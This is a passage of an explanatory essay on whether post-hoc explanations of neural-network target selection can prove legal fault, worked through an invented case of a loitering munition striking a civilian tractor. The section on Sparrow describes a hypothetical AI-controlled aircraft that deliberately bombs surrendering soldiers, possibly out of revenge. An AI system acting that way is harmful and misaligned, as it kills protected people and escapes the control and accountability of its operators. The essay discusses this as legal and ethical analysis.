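# Whether post-hoc explanations of learned target selection can establish fault

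## How a neural network comes to select a target

Some weapons and targeting systems now pick out objects to attack with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the function's outputs mostly agree with the labels. Learned target selection means using a model trained this way to choose or nominate an object for attack. Nobody writes down what a gun or a tank looks like, so when the system strikes the wrong object, investigators have no written criterion to consult. They may turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after the event. What such an account could prove about fault depends partly on how the system gets from an image to a strike.

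In an invented case, a loitering munition (a drone with a warhead, able to circle an area while it searches for targets) is flying over farmland near a front line. A civilian tractor pulling a trailer enters the camera's view. The onboard network scores it 0.91 as a self-propelled gun. The engagement threshold is 0.85, so the munition dives and destroys the tractor.

### From the image to the threshold

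The camera delivers each colour frame as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, so a frame of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation to the sums, such as setting negative ones to zero. It repeats this on the results, layer after layer. The last layer outputs a list of boxes, each marking a place in the frame where there seems to be an object. This step is called detection. Each box also carries a raw score for every class on a list that the developers fixed before training.

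Raw scores can be any size, so the software usually converts them into shares that add up to one. The common formula, softmax, is

score of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

where z_k is the raw score of class k. Suppose the munition's list has only three entries, self-propelled gun, tractor and truck, and the raw scores are 4.0, 1.4 and 0.3. The exponentials come to about 54.6, 4.1 and 1.3, which makes 60 in all, and 54.6 divided by 60 is 0.91. (Some detectors score each class separately, and then the scores need not add up to one.) Notice that the shares would add up to one for a bus or a haystack too. Unless the developers gave the list an entry for "none of these", every box has to go somewhere on it.

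Next the software compares the class score of 0.91 with the threshold of 0.85. This is the first step whose reason anyone can read, because some person or committee chose the threshold. A higher one, such as 0.95, would have spared the tractor but let more real guns escape. A lower one would let fewer guns escape but lead to more mistaken strikes. The margin was thin. If the raw score for the gun had been 3.4 instead of 4.0, the class score would have been just under 0.85 and the munition would have flown on.

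A score of 0.91 can safely be read as a 91 per cent chance that the object is a gun only if somebody has checked that about 91 in every 100 objects with this score are guns. The check holds only for the mix of objects in the test. In a made-up example, the threshold lets through 95 per cent of guns and 2 per cent of tractors. On a test range with as many guns as tractors, about 98 of every 100 engagements hit guns. Over farmland with fifty tractors for each gun, the same network with the same threshold hits tractors slightly more often than guns.

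### Why the weights contain no written reason

Older-style software might have contained a line such as "if the vehicle has tracks and a barrel longer than four metres, class it as a gun". An investigator could find that line, see that the software had treated the trailer's drawbar as a barrel, and ask who wrote it. Training a neural network does not produce such a line.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds the network a labelled picture and computes a penalty, typically minus the logarithm of the score that the network gave the correct label. A picture of a tractor that scores 0.07 as a tractor gets a penalty of about 2.7; at 0.90, the penalty would be about 0.1. The procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this with more pictures. It does not specify which features the network should use, such as barrels, turrets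 or tracks. If the guns in the training pictures mostly stood on churned mud and the tractors mostly on grass, relying on mud lowers the penalty much as relying on barrels does, and the finished weights may well depend on it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Nobody chose or recorded it, and it is spread across many weights that also serve other functions, so no single number represents "mud".

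Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a neural network performs so many operations that it is functionally impossible to trace a path from data to prediction, and that the path would make no sense to a human anyway. The first claim needs qualifying, because an engineer who has the weights and the exact image can rerun the calculation and print every multiplication in it. The second claim holds, because that record would not be translated into terms such as "barrel" or "drawbar".

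Sullivan also distinguishes this mismatch from two more ordinary kinds of opacity, deliberate secrecy and the public's lack of technical knowledge. Military systems are likely to have all three. The difference matters to an inquiry because a court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for a lack of knowledge, but neither will turn the network's weights into reasons for selecting a target.

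### Weapons that engage and systems that advise

What happens after the box clears the threshold depends on how an armed force has built and deployed the system. In the tractor case, no person stands between the score and the dive, so the munition is an autonomous weapon on most accounts. The nearest thing to an international description is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* provisionally describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It includes weapons whose target parameters were set by a person beforehand, so the munition qualifies even though somebody programmed in "self-propelled guns" and a threshold of 0.85.

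Not every smart weapon selects its own target. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of homing munitions, which follow a target that a person picked before launch. Missile defence systems usually fall between homing munitions and fully autonomous weapons, since they select and engage incoming targets while an operator watches and can step in.

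A decision-support system, by contrast, presents relevant information or proposes options and leaves the choice to a person, under the definition adopted in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024). If the munition's network were used in such a system, the tractor would appear on an analyst's screen as a box marked "self-propelled gun, 0.91". The analyst would approve it, and an artillery battery some miles away would open fire. The image, weights and score would be the same as in the first version, but there would also be a human decision to examine. Evidence about that decision would include what the screen displayed, whether the analyst could call up a second image, how much time there was, and whether training had covered automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output.

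Lack of time may weaken human review of the targets a system proposes. According to Sullivan's essay for the Lieber Institute, Israeli officials credited a system known as the Gospel with raising the number of targetable sites in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. One officer checking 100 sites a day, without sleep, would have less than fifteen minutes for each. Approval given that quickly still counts as human approval, but it may add little to the system's score.

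### Three different questions

Someone who asks why the munition destroyed the tractor could be asking any of three questions. The first is why the network gave the tractor a score of 0.91, which depends on the image, the network's weights and the training pictures that shaped those weights. The second is why the strike happened. The score contributed, but people also set the threshold, launched the munition over farmland and decided that no operator needed to confirm the target. The third is who is to blame, which requires a standard of conduct and a person or body that fell short of it. The law recognises several kinds of fault, and different facts are needed to establish each.

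Post-hoc explanations account for the score. Suppose a perfect explanation of the 0.91 showed that the drawbar, in low sun, had raised the score just as a gun barrel does. That explanation would be the same under several different circumstances. The developer might have left towed trailers out of the training pictures even though the contract specified farmland. The developer might instead have warned in writing against using the munition over farmland, and a commander might have ignored the warning. Or everyone might have behaved reasonably, and the tractor might have been one of the few errors per hundred that testing had predicted.

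Salmanowitz asked early on whether the designer or the official who authorised the weapon's use should be held responsible, and what to do if nobody can tell what went wrong. Salmanowitz's hopeful answer was that operators would test a weapon in simulation, study its explanations and only then decide which tasks to delegate to it. Whoever delegated a task could then be held responsible for a later failure. This is sensible, but it uses explanations before the strike, as evidence of what the person delegating had reason to know. An explanation computed afterwards gives an inquiry no evidence of what that person knew at the time.

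### Who asked for explanations, and what states have agreed

The demand for explanations of AI began with the need for soldiers to trust their equipment. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, launched a programme on explainable AI. It called explanations "essential if future warfighters are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. By late 2018, when DARPA was about to assess the first phase, existing methods could list the factors behind an output or highlight the decisive parts of an image. The programme aimed to help people use the systems better, not to prove fault.

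In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, treats opacity as an obstacle both to predicting what a weapon will do and to holding anyone to account for what it did. The paper points out that civilian law already imposes duties of explicability, including towards people harmed by automated data processing. It argues that a similar rule for weapons would prohibit some kinds of system and, for the rest, would help the officials who review new weapons and those who must later judge how somebody used them. The claim about later judgement is the one that matters for the tractor, and it assumes that a usable explanation can be obtained.

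Governments have mostly asked for less. NATO's first AI strategy listed "Explainability and Traceability" among its principles, but Sullivan observes in a Lieber Institute essay that the revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by September 2024, omits explainability. Its signatories say instead that defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system. Sullivan regards this as a retreat because it covers what goes into the model but not the model itself. This may matter less for an inquiry into fault, since a record showing that the training set contained no trailers would be useful even without an account of the 0.91.

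The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The 2023 wording that West quotes places duties on people. Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, and the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An investigator would have to check which version of the directive applied on the day of the strike.

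The words "traceable" and "explainable" have appeared in some UN drafts but not others. The experts' text of December 2025 used neither word. It asked states for understandable interfaces, training, and effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records that some participants in a January consultation complained about the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A later draft restored the terms. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised that draft's elements for reflecting areas of convergence among states.

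Delegates agreed on little about explainability when they debated a single subparagraph in September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Russia's delegate objected that the terms were unclear in both meaning and practical application. Pakistan's delegate argued that individual accountability and effective investigation are impossible after the event unless traceability and explainability are built in. The United States objected to any abstract requirement to understand a weapon system and said that the law of armed conflict contains no such norm. Türkiye's delegate considered it unsettled which individual bears responsibility, and on what factual basis, when a system engages without human intervention. The chair answered that this difficulty was why the draft contained terms like traceability.

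Britain's delegate offered the most exact definition of "traceable". In the United Nations transcript, it means that someone can reconstruct a system's life cycle, the lineage of its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs. It does not mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Any developer can keep records of the life cycle and data lineage. Reconstructing the decision logic is a very different task, because the trained weights do not supply it in readable form.

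The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls that report heavily watered down. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a promise of two more years of talks. According to Løvold, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding. No treaty on autonomous weapons currently obliges the state that launched the munition to explain the 0.91.

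## The kinds of fault and the facts each requires

Because no treaty on autonomous weapons applies, an inquiry into the tractor strike has to use the general law on products, negligence, armed conflict and state responsibility. In all of these, fault is conduct that falls short of a standard somebody had a duty to meet. To prove fault, an investigator must identify the person or body that had the duty, the standard, and the act or omission that failed to meet it.

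A cause need not be a fault. The low sun and the driver's choice of road both helped cause the strike, but neither was a fault. A malfunction need not involve fault either, since a gyroscope can seize in flight even if everyone who built and maintained it took proper care. It is debatable whether the munition malfunctioned. Its camera worked, its software ran as written, and every weight held the value the developer had approved. The network was wrong about the tractor, but it would have given that frame the same score of 0.91 at any time since its training ended.

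The law also sometimes makes a party pay without fault, under a rule called strict liability, which rests on a policy about who should bear the risks of a product or activity. If the tractor's driver died, a manufacturer might have to compensate the family even though nobody at the company was careless. Reporting such a judgment as a finding of blame would be a mistake, because it settles only who pays.

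### Defects in design and in warnings

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular item, such as a cracked casing. This category rarely applies to a neural network, because every munition carries a copy of the same weights.

The leading test for a defective design comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American product liability law that the American Law Institute issued in 1998. A design is defective, as quoted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, when "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". Lawyers call this the risk-utility test because the court weighs the harm avoided against the alternative's monetary cost and any loss of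 performance. *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, by the Restatement's two drafters, Henderson and Twerski, defends the requirement as the majority position in American case law.

Suppose that for $200,000 the developer could have added several thousand pictures of towed trailers to the training set, and that the retrained network would still accept 95 per cent of guns as targets but only 0.5 per cent of tractors instead of 2. Over farmland with fifty tractors for each gun, the expected number of tractors struck per gun present would fall from one to a quarter. The claim that the developer should have added the pictures would then be strong. A claim that the developer should have set the threshold at 0.95 would be weaker, even though that threshold would certainly have spared this tractor, because more real guns would escape and they might kill people too. A court has to judge the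 alternative over all the weapon's foreseeable uses, not only the accident before it.

Neither comparison depends on knowing why the first network gave the tractor 0.91. The claimant needs two versions of the system and a fair set of test pictures. An explanation that singled out the drawbar might still help the claimant's expert choose which alternative to build.

Under an older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of American states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of risk-utility. The test looks attractive to a claimant who cannot obtain the model's weights, but the ordinary user of a loitering munition is a soldier, who may well expect some errors, and the driver of the tractor was not a user.

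To succeed on a warning claim, the claimant must show that the danger was foreseeable, that a reasonable warning would have reduced it, and that the developer did not give the buyer that warning. If the developer warned in writing against use over farmland, this claim probably fails. The design claim may survive, since a manufacturer cannot always avoid liability for a dangerous product by warning about it.

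### Proving a defect without naming the flaw

Courts dealt with unexplained product failures long before neural networks. Under the American malfunction doctrine, a claimant can prove a defect by circumstantial evidence. In *Ramos v Howard Indus., Inc* (2008), the New York Court of Appeals required the claimant to show that the product did not perform as intended and to exclude every cause for which the manufacturer is not responsible. In an earlier case that the court discussed, a family blamed a refrigerator for a house fire and the defendants blamed grease on the stove. Three experts concluded that the fire started in the refrigerator, which was enough to send the claim to a jury.

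Ramos himself, a lineman, lost his case. He said that a transformer had exploded as he switched it on, but he made the allegation more than two years after his injury, and by then nobody could find the transformer. The manufacturer showed that it tested each unit and suggested that the power company's workers might have rewired this one badly. Ramos's expert could not rule that out, so the court dismissed the claim. One judge dissented, objecting that the manufacturer's theories were just as speculative when neither side could examine the transformer.

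Later courts have kept the doctrine but disagreed about how much evidence is enough. In 2025, a federal court in New York let a claim proceed over a utility pump that had allegedly started a fire. According to White and Williams' *A Matter of Circumstance*, the court explained that once the claimant has shown the first part, the manufacturer must propose another cause. Connecticut's highest court also accepted the doctrine, in a case about a burnt lawn tractor, but overturned the jury's verdict for the claimant (Justia, *Connecticut Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*). A three-part version, which Beglinger (2019) discusses in connection with a surgical robot, requires evidence of a malfunction and evidence that rules out both abnormal use and reasonable secondary causes.

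On a battlefield there are many other causes to eliminate. Somebody may have loaded the wrong settings, mud may have covered part of the lens, or the enemy may have tampered with the scene. Using the munition over farmland might itself count as abnormal use. The munition also destroyed itself in the strike, which seems to put the family in Ramos's position. But the developer should still have the weights. If the munition transmitted its last frames, an engineer can run the same network on the same image, whereas no one could test a missing transformer.

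The problem is harder if the error was a known one. FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) describes a woman who suffered a second-degree burn from a medical device whose label listed skin burns as a risk. The burn was beyond dispute, but it did not obviously show that her device had malfunctioned. If the munition's data sheet gave a 2 per cent error rate for tractors, its manufacturer could similarly argue that the strike was within normal performance. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* would define defect by a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations instead of by a flaw in the blueprint. Claimants would then not have to find a flaw in the weights, but they would still have to establish what performance people were entitled to expect.

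The European approach relies less on eliminating other causes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so courts have yet to apply it. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the manufacturer is liable without fault. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court will presume a defect in any of these situations:

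- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances;
- proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

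The last of these presumptions fits a neural network best. The Directive's preamble names machine learning as a source of such complexity (Council of the European Union, 2024). A claimant need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. The claimant still has to show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. Under the preamble, the second presumption also covers missing records, because a product without the logging equipment that the law requires counts as breaking a safety requirement.

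Other copies of the product can also supply evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* recounts a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The preamble to the EU directive adopts this idea for products from the same production series. The idea suits software unusually well because, although two pacemakers may differ slightly, munitions with the same weights will give the same frame the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. Proof of a defect in one version of the network could therefore support a claim about a munition that used that version and no longer exists.

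### Whether these rules reach a weapon

The Directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions and free software supplied outside commercial activity, but it does not exclude military products. White & Case's *Navigating product liability in high-security sectors* concludes that the Directive can apply to defence platforms. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so an army that lost a vehicle to its own munition could not. The driver's family could claim for the death, but probably not for the tractor, because the Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

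Several obstacles remain. The munition must have entered the market or service in the EU, so a weapon built elsewhere and supplied only to a foreign army would not be covered. A court would also have to accept that EU product law governs harm on a distant battlefield. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which might not include a mission recording that the defence ministry holds and keeps secret. And the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence.

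In the United States, the malfunction doctrine does not exclude weapons, but their suppliers have a defence that other manufacturers lack. It comes from Boyle v. United Technologies, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in 1988. A Marine helicopter co-pilot had drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

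This government contractor defence is awkward to apply to a trained network. The Court wanted to be sure that an official had considered the design feature. An official can consider the shape of a hatch, but nobody wrote down how the network would respond to a drawbar in low sun, so no official considered it. The contractor would answer that the government approved the training data, the threshold and the error rates, and that these are the specification. Contracts and meeting records would show how precise that specification was. The condition about warnings depends on what the developer knew. If its own tests had shown a weakness with trailers and it did not tell the government, the defence fails.

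Claims by the enemy's civilians face a further barrier. In Koohi v. United States (1992), families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988 sued, among others, companies that helped build the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against the companies because they arose from combat. Anyone relying on that ruling now has to read it with Hencely v. Fluor, a later Supreme Court case about a contractor's liability in a war zone.

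### Negligent testing and fielding

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. In the tractor case, the breach might be the developer's decision to skip a farmland trial, or an official's decision to approve the munition without one.

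One classic way to judge the breach is a formula from Judge Learned Hand in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Say a farmland trial would have cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a fatal mistake by five percentage points, and a court puts the loss at $10 million. The right-hand side is then $500,000, and skipping the trial was careless. Few courts calculate so literally, but the formula shows which facts matter, and all of them concern what the tester could have estimated beforehand.

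Foreseeability is therefore the central issue. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog consider how people can be at fault for behaviour they could not reasonably have anticipated. They attribute much of the fault to poor communication and education among those who build, buy and use a system. On this view, a developer might be blameless for failing to predict the mistake over the drawbar but still at fault for letting the army believe that the munition worked everywhere. An explanation produced after the strike, such as a heatmap highlighting the drawbar, may make the mistake look easy to predict when it was not.

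Military standards help define reasonable care, though not always precisely. West points out that "appropriate care", the phrase in the US-led Political Declaration, is not a legal standard in the law of armed conflict or international criminal law. West takes it to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions in context, informed by the system's function, their training on it, and their knowledge of the target and the surroundings. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, imposes a firmer duty on states that are party to it. They must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If that review never considered farmland, investigators would have reason to look for fault there.

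### Precautions before an attack

The same protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An investigator has to show that a check was available, that the commander had the time and means to make it, and that the commander did not make it.

Pacholska (2022) gives an example in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection, and an automated defence system marks them as a threat. In one variant, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska finds no breach if nothing more was feasible. In the other variant, the system fires without any separate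 confirmation, which Pacholska considers a clear breach. In this analysis, the legal outcome depends on the commander's effort to verify the information, regardless of whether the false information came from an advanced AI system or from the sentries.

If Pacholska is right, the reason for the 0.91 hardly matters to this kind of fault. The commander's lawyers might reply that the enemy had jammed the data link, so nobody could have checked the munition's view of the tractor. The inquiry would then turn to the decision to launch. The commander may have known that the link was unreliable and that farmers were at work, and could have kept the munition away from the fields or waited until dark.

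### The guilty mind in a war crime

A failure to take precautions is not automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. A commander who launched the munition to destroy guns did not intend to hit a tractor, and in most cases a prosecutor would not take the case further.

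Courts have differed on whether a commander who knew of a serious risk to civilians and attacked anyway is guilty of attacking them wilfully. In its Galić judgment of 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, roughly the conscious acceptance of an unjustified risk, is enough, while negligence is not. The International Criminal Court has been stricter. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites that court's 2008 decision in the Katanga case as requiring direct intent. Bo expects cases about autonomous weapons to move the law towards standards based on knowledge and risk, so that guilt depends on whether the user could foresee and understand the danger. Bo knew of no prosecution over an AI-enabled targeting system, so this remains a forecast.

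The choice of standard can determine whether a commander is guilty. If 2 per cent of tractors clear the threshold and a campaign's munitions encounter 200 tractors, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. A commander who had read the test report would have been almost certain that some tractor would be hit, while hoping each time that the target was a gun. That commander is not guilty if the standard is direct intent, but if it is recklessness, a court would have to decide whether the military gain justified the risk. Under either standard, the prosecutor needs proof of what the commander had read and understood before the launch.

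Programmers and the officials who review weapons might also face charges. Bo raises this possibility but does not settle under what conditions. The further a person is from the strike, the harder causation is to prove and the more an inquiry depends on ordinary documents such as emails, test reports and minutes.

### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, an internationally wrongful act requires conduct that the law attributes to the state and a breach of one of the state's obligations. A commander's launch of the weapon is easy to attribute to the state, even if the commander disobeyed instructions, because the armed forces are an organ of the state. Pacholska stresses that this body of law requires neither a guilty mind nor proof of a causal link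 between the physical act and the harm.

The reason for the score could matter to one question, whether the error excuses the state. States usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond their control that excuses them. But a design failure that they overlooked may, under certain conditions, make them responsible for an inadequate weapons review. Evidence that a cracked lens had blurred the tractor would therefore help the state, while evidence that the network had learned to treat drawbars as barrels would not. Pacholska leaves open how the law should classify bad information from an AI system, and warns against treating every such error as a technical fault.

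### The tractor case, fault by fault

| Kind of fault or liability | Fact to be proved | Usual evidence | Does the reason for the 0.91 bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design (US) | A reasonable alternative, such as training on trailers, would have cut the risk at an acceptable cost | Tests of both versions, cost estimates, development records | Partly: it may suggest which alternative to test |
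| Inadequate warning | The developer did not tell the army about a foreseeable danger over farmland | Manuals, letters, internal test reports | Slightly: it may show what the warning should have covered |
| Defect under the EU Directive (no fault needed) | The munition lacked the safety people may expect, or a presumption applies | Error rates, failures of the same version, missing logs, refusal to disclose | The claimant can do without it; the manufacturer may use it in rebuttal |
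| Negligent testing or fielding | A careful tester or official would have made a check that this one left out | Test plans, approvals, reports of earlier incidents | Partly: it matters if an ordinary test would have exposed the weakness |
| Failure to take precautions | The commander could have verified the target, or avoided the fields, and did not | Orders, data-link logs, other imagery, the time available | Hardly at all |
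| War crime | The commander meant to hit civilians or, on the wider view, knowingly accepted an unjustified risk | Orders, messages, briefings, proof of what the commander had read | No, unless the commander knew of the weakness before the launch |
| State responsibility | Conduct attributable to the state breached one of its obligations | Chain of command, evidence on precautions, the weapons review | Occasionally: it may separate a broken part from a bad design |

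### When nobody is at fault

There may be no fault under any row of the table. In one hypothetical case, the developer trained the munition's network on trailers and tested it over farmland, where it mistook one tractor in a thousand for a gun. The army had that error rate in writing when it bought the munition. The commander had reports that the farmers had left and a radar track consistent with a gun, and checked the area with a second drone an hour before launch. The munition then mistook a tractor for a gun.

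The mistake has to be reasonable as well as honest. A commander who sincerely trusted the munition but had ignored a report of two similar strikes the week before made an honest but unreasonable mistake. Whether a mistake is reasonable depends on what information reached the commander and what the commander did with it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake also clears the state. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Some scholars regard this obligation as purely objective, so that hitting a civilian by mistake is still a breach. Pacholska finds it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. This view has modest support from a 2005 award by the commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a 2017 ruling of the High Court in London, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand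 and the United States. States often compensate victims without admitting liability, but Pacholska gives this little weight as evidence of innocence, because they do the same after obvious violations. If the objective reading is correct, the facts that clear the developer and the commander would still leave the state responsible for the driver's death.

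## Whether fault can be shown without explaining the network

In most rows of that table, an inquiry could establish fault without learning why the network scored the tractor at 0.91. Many people find this hard to accept because they assume that no one is to blame for a machine's mistake, such as taking a tractor for a gun, unless someone can explain why the machine made it. Several well-known arguments seem to support this assumption, but most of them are about something other than explanation.

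### Control and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternative actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode.

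A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that uses a neural network to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lift had been altering its own settings since it went into service. An engineer could not have looked up what the lift had learned, either. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

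Matthias's argument depends partly on opacity but mainly on control. Even if a perfect explanation of the lift's behaviour arrived the next morning, the manufacturer would still have been unable to predict that behaviour in advance, so by Matthias's standard the responsibility gap would be no smaller.

The munition also differs from the lift in that its weights stopped changing when training ended, so the developer could measure before launch how often it mistook tractors for guns. Such statistics seem to help establish responsibility, though Matthias denies this. Matthias accepts that people can predict learning machines statistically, but argues that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not help settle who is responsible, because it does not guarantee against error. But a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is to blame for taking the risk, even without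 being sure whether there will be a crash. A commander who has read that 2 per cent of tractors score above the threshold is in much the same position. Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can bear responsibility for each death, because this is the minimum respect owed to the enemy. Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. The commander did not control what the machine chose. Punishing the machine would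 make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares using such weapons to using child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot answer for what they do, and concludes that it would be unethical.

Sparrow stipulates in his example that there was no targeting error and that the machine had reasons for attacking. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources, or perhaps the machine wanted revenge for other robots. The responsibility gap exists whichever reason is the true one, so a missing explanation cannot create it.

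Sparrow also accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where responsibility for a stray shell stays with the officer who decided to fire. A munition with fixed weights and a human-written list of target classes looks much more like artillery than like Sparrow's vengeful aircraft. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem even for the robots Sparrow had in mind.

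Sparrow does ask for explanations in one place, arguing that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. A heatmap would not meet this serious demand, because the tractor driver's family would want to know why somebody launched the munition over a field where people were working.

### What a commander must understand before attacking

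The law of targeting better supports the premise. In the essay for the Lieber Institute, Sullivan points out that law often depends on explanations. Police officers have to give reasons for arrests, and judges for rulings. A commander must decide honestly, from the facts available, whether a civilian has joined the fighting. Before an attack, a commander must also verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sullivan doubts that anyone can do this properly with a recommendation whose basis is unknown.

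If Sullivan is right, an analyst who sees only the tractor's score on a screen cannot verify the target. But this claim concerns what people must understand before they attack. If they attacked without that understanding, their ignorance counts as evidence of fault rather than an obstacle to finding it. An analyst may also be able to verify a target without understanding the network, for instance by checking a second image that shows the trailer.

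Errors of proportionality are harder to show, because a second image would not reveal whether a system had correctly weighed civilian deaths against military advantage. Sullivan cites Germany's view that abstract calculations of military advantage are impossible, and expects an opaque assessment to be only slightly easier to examine after an attack than during it. An inquiry could establish that a commander had handed over a judgement that the law expects from a person, but it might never establish whether that judgement was wrong. The premise is somewhat persuasive here, though the tractor munition makes no such assessment.

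### Soldiers cannot fully explain themselves either

If a soldier had fired on the tractor instead, the soldier could give reasons, but Kovite (2019), a legal adviser at the American Red Cross, doubts in *I, Black Box* that they would be the real ones. Kovite cites experiments in psychology. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to answer "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. They explained that they liked the box or that their mothers used it, and never mentioned the word pair. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the other one. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

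Kovite finds similar failures in combat. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on what they took to be men building a fighting position, at least one of them armed. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. Fighters had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week, which may have led the soldiers to see danger where there was none. Before the 2015 strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, which killed about 40 people, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the people were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, which assumed the answer to the question.

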